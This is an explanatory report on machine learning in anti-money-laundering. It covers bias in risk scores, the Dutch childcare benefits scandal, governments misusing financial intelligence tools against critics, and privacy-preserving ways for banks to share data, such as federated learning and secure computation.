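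That is a warning to banks that choose a model by accuracy alone. But the countries were assigned to simulated accounts, so the results can't show which nationalities a real bank flags too often. The division between fair and unfair effects is also debatable. If a nurse sends wages to her parents abroad because she is a migrant, the extra alerts she gets compared with a local colleague could count as acceptable under this test.

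*A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. It used postal codes to estimate cardholders' race or ethnicity and found no statistically significant differences between groups in how much the ten most important features contributed to a fraud model's scores. However, the test concerned card fraud, and similar contributions do not guarantee similar rates of false alerts. The public version of its dataset also replaces billing addresses with numeric codes, which are hard to match to real neighbourhoods.

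### How suspicion feeds itself

Unequal scrutiny can produce data that seem to justify it. Suppose groups A and B each have 100,000 customers, including 100 launderers. A bank checks a random 10 percent of group A and 5 percent of group B, and finds 10 launderers in A and 5 in B. If developers label everyone else as honest, as they usually do, A appears twice as risky as B, although both groups have the same rate of laundering.

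If the bank then divides its checks in proportion to the launderers it found, it will keep making two checks in A for every one in B. If it sends every check to the group that appears riskier, it will stop finding launderers in B, and its data will seem to confirm that B is safe.

Analysts' mistakes make this worse. If they wrongly report 1 percent of the innocent customers they check, they add about 100 false labels in group A and 50 in group B, ten times the number of launderers they found. A model trained on these labels would learn mainly from errors. If it used links between customers, as OCBC's model does, the errors could spread to relatives and friends.

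The bank in this example could find its error by dividing the number of launderers it found in each group by the number of customers it checked in that group, which gives 0.1 percent for both. Real banks rarely choose which customers to check at random, so they can infer little about unchecked customers from the launderers they find. The Italian model that flagged so many southern firms may have the same problem.

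### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The best-documented case of financial risk scoring gone wrong comes from the Dutch tax authority, which from 2013 used a self-learning model to flag childcare benefit claims that might be wrong or fraudulent. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff reviewed the highest-scoring claims by hand, but according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they received no information about why a claim had scored high.

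The authority applied the benefit rules on an all-or-nothing basis, so a parent who could not document a small part of the childcare costs might have to repay a whole year's benefit or more. Tens of thousands of families were affected, and many went deep into debt. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

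The model caused only part of this. Officials also pursued groups of parents because of other suspicions, and for years the courts upheld the demands for full repayment. Even with a perfectly fair model, parents would have faced ruin over small paperwork mistakes.

The Dutch authority was looking for errors in benefit claims and could demand money back, whereas a bank that closes an account over suspected laundering normally returns the balance unless the authorities have frozen it. But Dutch parents at least received a decision that they could challenge in court. A bank customer may never learn that a suspicious activity report exists, so a pattern of unfair reports could take longer to discover. Human review has the same weakness in both systems, because an analyst who does not know why a model gave a high score has little basis for rejecting it.

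### Are rules and people any better?

Older monitoring systems also flag many innocent people. Nahimana and Gaba note that more than 90 to 95 percent of alerts from rule-based systems are often reported to be false. The British firm that routinely counted cousins as family members of a PEP did so under a human-written policy that didn't require machine learning.

There is also reasonable evidence that models can reduce false alerts. False alerts at OCBC fell by more than half after the bank replaced its rules, and HSBC reports a similar fall.

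A model can meet the standard in the opening example, but it may then miss most of the laundering. In Nahimana and Gaba's simulated test, the strictest setting of their LightGBM model wrongly flagged only 8 of about 1.4 million honest payments, a false-positive rate of about 0.0006 percent. That is well below the 0.008 percent the example requires, but at that setting the model missed more than 96 percent of the laundering.

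A new model can reduce false alerts overall while increasing them for some groups. If it cuts a bank's false alerts from 1,000 to 500 a month, but those about migrants rise from 200 to 250, migrants are worse off even though most customers are better off. The bank would see this only if it counted errors separately for each group.

It is much easier to test a model for bias than an analyst. A bank can give a model the same case twice, changing only the customer's country, and see whether the decision changes. An analyst may remember the case or guess the purpose of the test. But a model's bias may stay hidden until somebody tests for it, whereas anyone who reads a policy can see that it includes cousins.

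## Can governments use these tools against opponents?

A government can use these tools against an opponent by choosing the person first and then looking for a crime. Anti-kleptocracy work is especially vulnerable to this because the officials who control the police, the courts and the financial intelligence unit (FIU) may be the ones who should be investigated. In Equatorial Guinea, for example, the ruling family would have controlled any software the government bought to trace the country's stolen timber money.

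A government can abuse these powers by accusing opponents of crimes that never happened. It can also prosecute opponents who did break the law while ignoring supporters who did the same, or protect an ally by closing the case or the office that brought it. A false charge may collapse if an independent court examines the evidence. Selective prosecution is harder to challenge in court, because the evidence against each defendant may be sound. When a government shields an ally, there may be no defendant or case file, so outsiders may never learn of it.

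### How financial rules become weapons

RUSI's *Suppression Laundering* examines 126 people and organisations in 34 countries that governments targeted with anti-money-laundering powers between 2013 and 2023. Most cases came from autocracies and partly democratic states, and a few from democracies. Half of the cases involved individual activists, journalists, opposition politicians and business people rather than nonprofit organisations. The researchers collected known cases, so the total does not show how common the abuse is.

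The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) requires every country to have an FIU that can demand information from banks, and to let authorities freeze assets before a trial. In some countries, police or prosecutors tell the FIU to collect a critic's bank records, or give it just enough "evidence" to justify suspicion. Even without a conviction, a freeze can stop an organisation from paying its staff for months. RUSI found courts that never set a date for the appeal, and banks that kept accounts frozen after the order expired because they were waiting for official permission to release the money.

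Tunisia shows why the independence of these bodies matters. Its FIU is part of the central bank. According to FATF Platform's *New Guide Highlights Abuse of FATF Tools in Tunisia*, the central bank and the judiciary have become directly accountable to the executive since the country's autocratic turn in 2022. The same leaders can therefore influence both an asset freeze and the appeal against it.

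FATF has twice revised Recommendation 8, its standard on nonprofits, after governments used it to justify heavy restrictions on charities. RUSI's *FATF’s Recommendation 8* predicts that the latest changes will do little for due process, partly because governments also use other standards to target journalists and politicians. ECNL (2026), a European centre for nonprofit law, examines how some governments now cite FATF to justify laws against "foreign agents".

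None of the methods RUSI describes requires machine learning. An official who already knows whom to target needs only access to the records and the power to freeze an account.

### Russia, China, Canada and Ukraine

In August 2019 Russian investigators accused Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation, which had exposed officials' hidden wealth, of laundering about 1 billion roubles. Courts froze its accounts. A Moscow court declared the foundation extremist in 2021, and in January 2022 Russia's financial intelligence unit added Navalny to its list of terrorists and extremists, whose accounts Russian banks must freeze. The authorities were using anti-money-laundering law against people who traced stolen assets. They already knew whom they wanted to list, and there is no public evidence that machine learning helped choose the names.

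China has pursued people accused of economic crimes abroad since 2014 through a campaign called Fox Hunt. Some of them may well have stolen public money, but the methods used against them can still be illegal. In 2023 a New York jury convicted three men over a campaign to force a former Wuhan official to return from New Jersey. China had accused the official of taking bribes. One of the men was a retired police sergeant working as a private investigator, and another left a threatening note at the official's home. The case involved surveillance and intimidation, with no known use of machine learning.

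RUSI's *Authoritarian Abuses* cites Canada as a stable democracy that used these measures to deal with public disorder. In February 2022 the government invoked emergency powers against convoys protesting Covid rules, and allowed banks to freeze participants' accounts without a court order. Banks froze about 280 accounts, largely using names supplied by the police, so identifying the targets again did not require a model. In 2024 the Federal Court ruled that invoking the powers was unreasonable and that the financial measures violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches.

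In July 2025, Ukraine's parliament passed a law putting the country's two main anti-corruption bodies under the prosecutor general, a presidential nominee, while they were investigating people close to the president. Critics saw this as an attempt to shield the president's allies, while the government said it was removing Russian influence. After protests and pressure from the European Union, parliament restored the bodies' independence nine days later. Software could not have prevented this, because the law let the prosecutor general stop a case regardless of the evidence.

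### The American dispute over bank data

In the United States, conservatives and progressives have each accused the government of treating their politics as a sign of crime. *Financial Surveillance in the United States* (2024), a report by the House Judiciary Committee's Republican majority staff, describes how Bank of America gave the FBI a list of customers in the weeks after Trump supporters attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The list covered customers who had used the bank's cards around Washington between 5 and 7 January. According to a retired FBI analyst, the bank put at the top of the list anyone who had ever used its cards to buy a gun.

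A senior FBI official testified that the bank had sent the list without being asked, and that he withdrew it from FBI systems because the leads contained no allegation of a federal crime. But the committee obtained emails in which the FBI gave the bank broad search criteria. Federal agencies also shared material with other banks that suggested searching for payments containing "MAGA" or "TRUMP", and for purchases from certain gun and sporting-goods shops. These are simple keyword and category searches, not machine learning.

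The agencies had a serious reason to look for suspects after a violent attack and before a presidential inauguration. The FBI's director said the bureau had recalled the Bank of America data to avoid even the appearance of overreach. The FBI first emailed the bank about these searches on 15 January 2021, while Trump was still president, so the Biden administration cannot have started them.

American investigators usually need a subpoena or other legal process to see a customer's bank records, but banks can file a suspicious activity report (SAR) without one. In its follow-up report of December 2024, the House Judiciary Committee accuses the FBI of exploiting this by telling banks which people it found suspicious and encouraging reports on them. The report also describes a Treasury advisory group's plans to test artificial intelligence for monitoring customers. The committee's two reports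 give good evidence that agencies circulated overly broad criteria, but much less evidence about how many people banks reported because of their politics. Bank of America refused to hand over its own filing, saying the law kept it confidential.

### Account closures and political violence

In August 2025 President Trump cited the same searches in an executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (White House, 2025). The order opposes "politicized or unlawful debanking", which it defines as restricting someone's access to financial services because of their political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business activities that the bank dislikes for political reasons. It gave regulators 180 days to remove "reputation risk" from the guidance they use to examine banks, and 120 days to review banks for past or current policies that encouraged such debanking. Banks that broke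 the law could face fines.

The government argues that people need bank accounts, and that vague concerns about reputation let banks or regulators punish lawful views. The argument is reasonable, but a bank's motive can be hard to prove. A bank may close an account because a model gave it a high risk score, and the model may have used donations or contacts that correlate closely with the customer's politics. In December 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, reported preliminary findings that the nine largest had restricted services to lawful industries such as oil and firearms. These findings support the complaint about disfavoured businesses more than the claim that banks closed accounts over individuals' political beliefs.

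The order also criticises government-directed surveillance, but its instructions concern banks and their regulators. It places no new limit on what the FBI can ask banks to search for.

Seven weeks later Trump signed NSPM-7, the White House memorandum *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025). It followed the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk and cites other attacks, including two attempts on Trump's life. The memorandum argues that such violence comes from organised campaigns and that investigators must find their funders. It tells the Treasury to trace the money and advise banks on what to report, and tells the tax authority to refer to prosecutors organisations that finance political violence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted by VOA, said that legitimate charities were increasingly being used to hide such funding.

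GCN, an association of nonprofits in Georgia, explains that NSPM-7 creates no new legal authority but directs agencies to use their existing powers aggressively. Critics object to its description of the threat, which lists "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" among the common threads of the violence, along with extremism on migration, race and gender. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, argues that domestic terrorism investigations are deterring people from lawful protest.

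The committee's Republican staff had made a similar objection to a 2021 FBI bulletin that listed opposition to gun laws and Covid measures among the grievances that might drive extremists to violence. Neither document makes an opinion a crime, but opinions are a poor way to search for attackers. If 100 people are planning attacks, and 80 of them hold a view that 10 million peaceful people share, a search for that view would find the 80 plotters and the 10 million others. Only 0.0008 percent of the people found would be planning attacks.

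Tracing money works better if attackers depend on organised funding. The US Treasury (2026) found in its own risk assessment that lone attackers inspired by foreign terrorist groups mostly fund their cheap attacks themselves, which limits what banks can detect. If domestic attackers also fund themselves, tracing donations will identify many activists and few attackers. The government's argument is stronger for groups that buy weapons or pay people to commit crimes.

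### What has happened since the memorandum

The US attorney general may recommend labelling groups "domestic terrorist organizations" and must send the president a list of them. The Intercept's *Are You on Trump’s List of Domestic Terrorists?* (2025) reported that the administration would not disclose the names. A group can hardly contest its inclusion if it does not know it is listed.

The administration has been more open about foreign groups. According to JURIST's *US Treasury sanctions Palestine Action, two other groups over alleged terrorism ties* (2026), the administration designated four far-left groups abroad in the autumn of 2025, and in August 2026 the Treasury sanctioned two people and three more organisations: Britain's Palestine Action, Italy's Autistici Inventati and a network called Masar Badil. The Treasury acted under a 2001 order that lets the government block the property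 of designated terrorists and their supporters. Americans who send money to a sanctioned group therefore risk penalties.

Investigators have also looked at domestic organisations and donors. Crozier (2026) reported in *China-based Marxist funding activism now under DOJ investigation*, citing an unnamed source, that a grand jury was examining a former technology executive who funds left-wing activism. Gunn (2026) reported in *Top SPLC official allegedly funneled $1.2M to neo-Nazi informant* that prosecutors allege an official of the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, helped pass more than $1.2 million of donors' money to an informant inside a neo-Nazi organisation. Federal prosecutors in Alabama have announced charges against Heidi Beirich, a well-known critic of the far right, according to *Trump DOJ Brings Criminal Charges Against Outspoken Critic of Far-Right* (Talking Points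 Memo, 2026).

These allegations may turn out to be true, and an organisation that deceives its donors should not escape prosecution because the government dislikes its politics. To show selective enforcement, critics would need evidence that prosecutors knew of comparable conduct by the government's supporters and ignored it. The public reports on these cases do not provide that evidence or show that NSPM-7 led to every case. There is also no public sign that machine learning was used to choose the targets.

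*How Trump's Treasury is shifting sanctions to punish his critics* (Eisner and Benincasa, 2026) describes US sanctions on Colombia's president, a UN human rights expert and the Brazilian judge Alexandre de Moraes. The Treasury accused de Moraes of censorship and arbitrary detention. He was overseeing the prosecution of Jair Bolsonaro, a former Brazilian president and Trump ally. Human Rights First's *U.S. Global Magnitsky and Related Sanctions End of Year Update* (2026) notes that the US government lifted the sanctions on de Moraes within months, after relations with Brazil had warmed. If better relations were the reason, the sanctions served more as a diplomatic bargaining tool than as a response to abuse. The same programme exists partly to punish corrupt foreign officials, so political use could weaken its credibility in kleptocracy cases.

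Governments can also protect allies by cutting back enforcement. The US government closed its kleptocracy units in 2025, which made it harder to pursue corrupt foreign officials. Its stated reason was to concentrate on cartels, and there is no public evidence that it aimed to shield anyone in particular.

### What machine learning changes

Governments used to need accountants to spend months searching ten years of an opponent's payments, companies and property, which limited political investigations. Software can do much of that search in hours and repeat it for every opposition donor. American officials already ran about 3.4 million searches of banks' reports in 2023, according to the December report.

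A long search is also likely to find something that looks suspicious. Suppose a model wrongly flags one honest payment in 1,000, and its errors are independent. The chance that it flags at least one of a person's *n* honest payments is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If a model wrongly flags one in every 1,000 legitimate payments, someone with 200 payments has an 18 percent chance of at least one false flag. A business owner with 5,000 payments has a 99.3 percent chance and would get about five false flags on average, even though the model is equally accurate for both people. These figures are only illustrative, because real errors tend to cluster. Opposition leaders, campaign groups and their donors often have complicated finances, so an official who wants grounds to investigate them can probably find some.

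A government can also single out opponents when people search the files, but a model's score looks more neutral. Suppose a ministry runs an unbiased model on 1,000 opposition donors and on none of the government's donors. If the model flags 5 percent of them, the ministry has 50 suspects, all from the opposition. Its lawyers can truthfully tell a court that the model doesn't use political affiliation. The bias comes from the ministry's choice of whose records to score, so testing the model alone would miss it.

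Officials can also influence a model without changing its code. In June 2026, the US Treasury (2026) and other agencies gave banks 18 warning signs of fraud linked to unlawful employment and asked them to include a key term in the resulting SARs. Such guidance is routine, and this example was not aimed at political opponents. But banks train models on what their analysts report, so if a government issued warning signs that described its critics, the models could give those critics higher scores even after the guidance was withdrawn.

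### Can scores expose selective enforcement?

Supporters of automation can reply that a consistent score also makes favouritism easier to detect. Suppose a model gives high-risk scores to 200 of the government's allies and 100 of its opponents. If prosecutors investigate 10 of the allies (5 percent) and 60 of the opponents (60 percent), they would have to explain the difference, which might have an innocent cause, such as better witnesses in the cases against opponents.

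The comparison fails if the scores are biased. A model trained on past prosecutions, mostly of opponents, might flag only 15 of the 200 suspicious allies, which would leave the other 185 out of the comparison. If the 10 allies whom prosecutors investigated were all among those 15, the investigation rate for allies would appear to be 67 percent instead of 5 percent, and enforcement would look fair.

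To be useful as evidence of selective enforcement, the scores would have to meet several conditions:

- The agency scores everyone in a defined group, such as all ministers and members of parliament, using the same data and threshold.
- The training labels come from sources that the government does not control.
- The agency records every search, including those that officials make by hand, and its reasons for opening or dropping each case.
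- Someone outside the government can see the scores and the decisions together.

A government that wants to protect its allies has little reason to publish its software's flags. Armenia, for example, keeps the flags on officials' asset declarations secret. Where the declarations themselves are public, journalists can at least calculate their own scores and compare them with the list of prosecutions.

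Researchers can make a rougher comparison without machine learning. The political scientists Peter Lorentzen and Xi Lu studied China's anti-corruption campaign and found that officials with personal ties to Xi Jinping appeared to be exempt from investigation, while ties to other top leaders gave no special protection. Their results also suggested that the campaign was a real attempt to reduce corruption, so the same campaign can catch guilty officials and still spare the leader's friends.

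### Requests sent abroad

A government that cannot reach an exile's property itself can ask other countries for help. RUSI warns that a mutual legal assistance request can give the government a critic's bank details, which it may then use in a smear campaign. Such cases were a small minority of those in RUSI's study, and it had found none in which a government abused the network that financial intelligence units use to share information.

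INTERPOL, the international police organisation, began testing the Silver Notice with 52 countries and territories in January 2025. A Silver Notice asks police elsewhere for information about a person's assets, such as houses, vehicles, bank accounts and companies. Italy requested the first one, about a senior member of the mafia. The requesting country can use the replies to prepare a formal request for seizure, but the notice itself doesn't freeze anything. For a state robbed by its former rulers, a Silver Notice could be much faster than writing separately to dozens of governments.

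INTERPOL's General Secretariat checks each notice before circulating it. Article 3 of its constitution forbids INTERPOL from any activity of a political, military, religious or racial character. When a case has both political and ordinary criminal elements, INTERPOL considers which predominate. Russia accused Bill Browder, an investor who campaigned for sanctions on Russian officials, of financial crimes. In 2013 INTERPOL rejected Russian requests concerning him because it judged them predominantly political.

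Browder was famous, and his dispute with Russia was easy to research. A request about a little-known exile may describe an ordinary fraud, and the reviewers depend heavily on what the requesting country tells them. Selective prosecution is even harder to detect, because the request may contain sound evidence and the reviewers lack information about people the country has chosen not to pursue.

A Silver Notice is also less visible than a Red Notice, which asks police to locate and provisionally arrest someone. An arrested person knows about the request and can usually challenge extradition in court. Someone whose assets police are looking up may never find out, and the police's reply could reveal to a hostile government where that person lives. People can ask an independent commission to check INTERPOL's files and delete improper data, but they first need a reason to suspect that a file exists.

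## Who ends up holding the financial data?

Police who answer a Silver Notice can report only what they find in the records they can access. Banks, regulators and police are now combining more of those records, because laundered money usually passes through several banks and often several countries. The combined data can expose schemes that no single bank would notice, but they also give whoever controls them a detailed view of many innocent people's lives.

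### Why one bank sees too little

Suppose a minister's company at Bank A sends $30,000 to each of three accounts, at Banks B, C and D. The next day, each account sends $29,500 to a second company at Bank E, which buys a flat. Bank A sees a customer pay three people. Banks B, C and D each see one payment arrive and one leave, and Bank E sees a company receive money from three payers. Only someone with all five banks' records can see that $88,500 of the original $90,000 reached the second company. FATF's *Partnering in the Fight Against Financial Crime* (2022) compares each institution's view to one small piece of a large puzzle.

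The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, has tested how much combining payment data across institutions and countries helps detect money laundering. Its *Project Aurora* (2023) simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses using 29 financial institutions in six countries. Some of these people and businesses laundered money by passing it through layers of accounts or by making deposits too small to be reported. The study compared a rule-based system with four machine-learning models, first on each institution's payments separately, then on each country's, then on all six countries' together.

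When each institution worked alone, rules found at most 25 percent of the launderers, and machine learning found more than twice as many. A graph neural network with access to payments in all six countries found about 80 percent. Much of the improvement therefore came from replacing the rules rather than from pooling data. Pooling had a clearer effect on false alerts. For every 1,000 false alerts that the separate rules raised, the machine learning models typically raised about 600 when each institution worked alone and about 250 when data was pooled nationally.

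The simulation probably favoured pooling because its laundering schemes were designed to run through many accounts at different institutions, none lasted more than 14 days, and every institution kept complete records in the same format. Payment data also do not show which customers are PEPs. BIS notes that banks would have to share that information too, which would make the pool more sensitive.

A later project by BIS and the Bank of England found a much smaller gain. BIS's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems* simulated a year of payments from 1.8 million accounts at eight British banks. Here the banks already used machine learning, and when they flagged the riskiest 1 percent of accounts, they found 44 percent of the criminal ones. The payment system's operator, which saw payments between all the banks but knew little about the customers, found 39 percent.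 When the banks added the operator's risk scores to their own models, they found 49 percent.

About 1 percent of the simulated accounts were criminal. In a population of a million accounts, the banks would therefore flag 10,000. Working alone, they would find 4,400 of the 10,000 criminal accounts. With the operator's help, they would find 4,900, and the other 5,100 flags would still fall on innocent customers. BIS calls the improvement "material, but small". The gain was larger for types of laundering absent from the models' training data, where the share found rose from 33 to 41 percent. The project left out business accounts and cross-border payment systems, so it provides little evidence about the shell companies and foreign transfers that kleptocrats use.

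### Who can see what

FATF (2026) counts at least 84 partnerships worldwide in which public bodies and private firms share information about financial crime. Access to the data varies widely among these and similar arrangements.

| Arrangement | What it combines | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (wound down) | Payments at five Dutch banks | A company owned by the banks |
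| COSMIC, Singapore | Information on customers with warning signs at six banks | The participating banks and the regulator |
| Data Fusion, UK | Data from eight banks and law enforcement | A joint team of officials and bank staff |
| SafeAML, Germany | Requests and replies about suspicious payments at three banks | The banks, but not the state-owned trustee that passes them on |
| Fraud register, France | Suspicious account numbers, without names, for 13 months | Banks and other payment firms, through the central bank |
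| FinCEN's database, US | SARs and reports of large cash transactions | FinCEN and the agencies it authorises |

Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) came closest to a full pool of payments. Its five founding banks handled 9.8 billion payments a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light*. Ropes & Gray's *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2020) explains that the banks set it up as a private company in July 2020 while still waiting for Dutch law to change to allow collective monitoring. The Dutch data protection authority opposed the proposed law in 2022, warning of mass surveillance by banks.

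In early 2024, Mondaq's *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire* reported that TMNL's monitoring did not comply with the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation. That July, O'Donoghue's *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (2024) reported that the banks had decided to close TMNL for this reason, and that the closure seemed premature to the Dutch FIU. The Paypers' *TMNL adapts its operations to the AMLR* (2024) presented the same decision as an adaptation that the banks welcomed.

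Banks use Singapore's COSMIC platform to share information about customers whose accounts show signs of certain crimes, rather than to pool everyone's payments. It currently covers the misuse of companies, laundering through trade, and financing the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, built the platform with six commercial banks and can see everything they share. This lets it check that they use the platform properly, but it also gives a government body a direct view of the banks' suspicions.

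British officials plan to combine much more data. The National Crime Agency expects to turn Data Fusion into a full financial intelligence service in 2027–28, with more sectors and a global network of partners. Its new Online Crime Centre also brings in telecoms and technology companies, at first to fight fraud and common cybercrimes. Each addition has a reason, since criminals use phones and social media as well as banks, but each also makes the combined record more revealing.

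FinCEN holds banks' suspicious activity reports (SARs) and cash reports rather than a full record of payments. It received about 4.6 million SARs and 20.8 million cash reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In 2020 BuzzFeed News and ICIJ published the FinCEN Files, based on more than 2,100 leaked SARs. The leak showed that large banks had kept moving money they considered suspicious, which the public had good reason to know. It also exposed a weakness of any central store of such data, since one insider can release confidential suspicions about people whom no court has judged.

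The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) will directly supervise about 40 of the riskiest financial firms from 2028, keep a database of supervisors' findings, and run the network through which European financial intelligence units exchange information. It will not hold a general database of customers' payments. It will influence payment data mainly through the rules it sets and the joint investigations it coordinates.

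### What Article 75 allows

Article 75 of the EU regulation, which applies from July 2027, gives European banks a legal basis for sharing information. The European Union's *Exchange of information in the framework of partnerships for information sharing* (2024), as the article is titled, covers partnerships within one country or across borders, with or without public authorities as members. The main conditions are:

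- Before a partnership starts, supervisors must check its compliance arrangements, in consultation with data protection authorities. The partnership must also have completed a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to people's privacy.
- Members may share only what is strictly necessary, and only about customers who present a higher risk or about whom they need more information to judge the risk.
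- They may share the output of an algorithm only if people have adequately overseen the process that produced it.
- A bank must keep records of what it shares, and must assess other members' information for itself before refusing or dropping a customer.
- Members may pass shared information to outsiders only in limited cases, such as in a report to an FIU.

The limit on which customers a partnership can discuss is the clearest obstacle to a system like TMNL, which searched the payments of customers nobody suspected. The limit protects those customers, but it would also make the minister's scheme hard to find. Banks B, C and D each saw an ordinary payment, so they had no reason to consider their customers risky until someone compared the records.

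In Canada, firms must write a code of practice for sharing information, and the federal privacy commissioner must approve the code before they share any. But FATF's *Information Sharing to Combat Illicit Finance* (2026) finds that in many countries, anti-money-laundering and data protection authorities still have little contact.

### When many banks rely on one judgement

A single warning shared between banks can have large effects. In a British case that FATF describes, one bank warned another about a customer who deposited a lot of cash and quickly moved it on. The second bank found a network that had handled more than £10 million, some of it legitimate. It restricted more than £1 million, of which police froze £159,000, and sent seven warnings to other firms. It then wrote a new monitoring rule, which in testing produced more than 200 alerts, over 80 suspicious activity reports and another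 £515,000 in frozen money.

A mistaken warning could spread in the same way. In a sample of six British firms, 65 percent of investigations prompted by shared intelligence led the receiving firm to take what FATF calls positive risk management action. The figure shows that firms often act on each other's warnings, but it doesn't measure how many of the customers had done anything wrong.

Banks also rely on the same commercial suppliers for screening lists. Suppose three banks use separate lists, and each list wrongly includes 1 percent of innocent people. If the errors are independent, only one innocent person in a million is on all three. If the banks buy the same list, one in 100 is wrongly flagged at every bank. The overlap in errors between real suppliers' lists falls between these extremes, because the suppliers draw on many of the same sanctions lists and news articles.

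The World-Check database listed London's Finsbury Park Mosque under "terrorism" because of its history under earlier leaders. HSBC closed the mosque's account in 2014, saying only that it fell outside the bank's "risk appetite", so it is unclear whether the listing influenced the decision. Thomson Reuters, which then owned World-Check, apologised in 2017 and paid the mosque £10,000 plus legal costs. The payment was small for a company whose customers included most of the world's largest banks, and the mosque could sue only because it had found out about the entry.

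Shared blockchain software carries a similar risk. If Chainalysis wrongly links an address to a criminal service, every exchange and agency that uses its data may see the same false link, and their agreement can look like independent confirmation. The judge in the Bitcoin Fog case treated the software's wide use as a point in its favour.

Investigation platforms create another kind of dependence. In 2018 the US Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators signed a contract worth up to $99 million with Palantir, whose software combines records from many sources. The agency keeps its records, but its analysts' work may become hard to move to another system. When New York's police ended a contract with Palantir in 2017, BuzzFeed News reported a dispute over whether the company had to hand over the department's analysis in a form other software could read. In Germany, police use of Palantir's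 software led to a 2023 Constitutional Court ruling that limited automated data analysis.

### Learning from records without sharing them

Privacy-enhancing technologies let banks compute on combined data without showing each other the raw records. One of them, federated learning, trains a shared model while the data stay where they are. Suppose Bank A has 300,000 customers and Bank B has 100,000, and each trains the same model on its own records. Bank A's version gives a weight of 0.8 to money leaving an account within a day, and Bank B's gives it 0.4. A central server averages the two in proportion to the number of customers:

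(300,000 × 0.8 + 100,000 × 0.4) / 400,000 = 0.7

Both banks start the next round of training from the averaged weight, 0.7, so each has learned something from the other's customers without seeing their data. But if a customer of Bank A pays a customer of Bank B, neither bank can see the whole chain of payments, and averaging weights does not join the parts each bank sees.

Secure multiparty computation can combine the records themselves. Suppose a man receives £6,000 in cash deposits at Bank A and £7,000 at Bank B, and the banks want his total:

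1. Bank A picks a random number, 9,200, and sends it to Bank B. It keeps the difference, 6,000 − 9,200 = −3,200.
2. Bank B picks 2,500, sends it to Bank A, and keeps 7,000 − 2,500 = 4,500.
3. Bank A adds what it kept to what it received and gets −700. Bank B does the same and gets 13,700.
4. The banks reveal these two sums, which add up to £13,000.

The random numbers hide each bank's figure during the calculation, but Bank A can work out Bank B's figure by subtracting its own £6,000 from the total. The banks could use a more elaborate method that reveals only whether the total exceeds £10,000, but Bank A would still learn that Bank B's figure is more than £4,000. When more banks take part, the result reveals less about each one, but it still reveals something.

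A third method, homomorphic encryption, allows calculations on encrypted data. The Aurora researchers tried to encrypt all the payment data, but the files became too large to process, even with up to 70 gigabytes of memory, so they encrypted only the identifying details and added random noise to the payment data. The table compares the best model's results in four arrangements with those of rules that each institution applied separately.

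| Arrangement | Launderers found | Reduction in false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| One protected pool for all countries | about 75% | about 80% |
| National pools, with federated learning between countries | about 70% | more than 75% |
| National pools only | about 60% | close to 80% |
| Federated learning between individual institutions | slightly under 70% | about 40% |

Federated learning between institutions found many more launderers than rules each institution ran separately, but it reduced false alerts by only about 40 percent. A graph neural network had achieved the same reduction within a single institution, so the shared training appears to have done little to protect innocent customers from false alerts.

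### FedGraph-VASP

In *FedGraph-VASP*, Commey, Nkoom and colleagues (2026) try to restore the links that federated learning loses. Their system is for companies that hold or exchange cryptocurrency. For each account that deals with customers of another company, a graph neural network produces an embedding that summarises the account and its neighbours. The companies encrypt these embeddings and exchange them along with the model's weights. During training, each company's model learns to describe a shared account much as the others do.

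The main test used 203,769 bitcoin transactions, divided among three simulated companies. Only 0.24 percent of the links connected transactions at different companies. Models trained separately had an F1 score of 0.389. Ordinary federated learning, in which the companies share model weights, raised it to 0.499. Exchanging embeddings as well raised it only to 0.508 and increased the data sent in each round from 131 kilobytes to 18.5 megabytes. In earlier studies, models with access to all the data scored between 0.61 and 0.80.

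A rival system, FedSage+, which predicts the missing neighbours instead of exchanging information about them, scored 0.453. Its reported precision of 0.90 and recall of 0.48, combined directly, would give an F1 of about 0.63. Averaging over several runs can produce a gap like this, but the gap makes the ranking of the systems less certain.

On a set of Ethereum accounts, collaborating through FedGraph-VASP produced worse results than using separate models. FedGraph-VASP scored 0.635, compared with 0.785 for separate models and 0.855 for FedSage+. Its precision was 52 percent, so nearly half of its flags were wrong, while separate models reached 86 percent. The links in this test joined accounts with similar features rather than accounts that had paid each other, so the test is weak evidence about real payment networks. Still, it shows that a bank should compare a shared model with its own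 before adopting it.

Zheng, Ni and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Networked Markets, Fragmented Data*. Using 1.4 million transactions from seven markets, they report that federated learning did as well as pooling the data. One obstacle was that each country scaled payment amounts by its own statistics, so the same number stood for different sums in different countries. Agreeing on a fixed scale helped. But the system's false-positive rate was 6.02 percent, or about 60,000 wrong flags per million honest transactions.

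Commey and colleagues also tested their system's privacy by attacking it. An attacker who obtained the embeddings could recover about a third of the variation in the accounts' original features. A second attack, which tried to tell whether a particular record had been in the training data, had a near-perfect AUC of 0.95. The researchers consider the second attack less serious because cooperating companies often already know who each other's customers are. But for a dissident hiding savings from a hostile government, the existence of the account may be the most dangerous fact to reveal.

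### What encryption does not protect

Mexican banks use a platform to warn each other about customers without sharing their names. Each bank converts a flagged person's identifying details into a hash, a code that is hard to reverse. Another bank can check whether a new applicant's hash matches, and the central computer never receives the underlying data. According to FATF, this has overcome the distrust that kept competing banks from cooperating.

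The platform can harm an innocent applicant even when it works as designed. If one bank flags someone by mistake, the other banks receive the same mistaken flag. Encryption does not check whether the flag was justified or give the applicant a way to challenge it.

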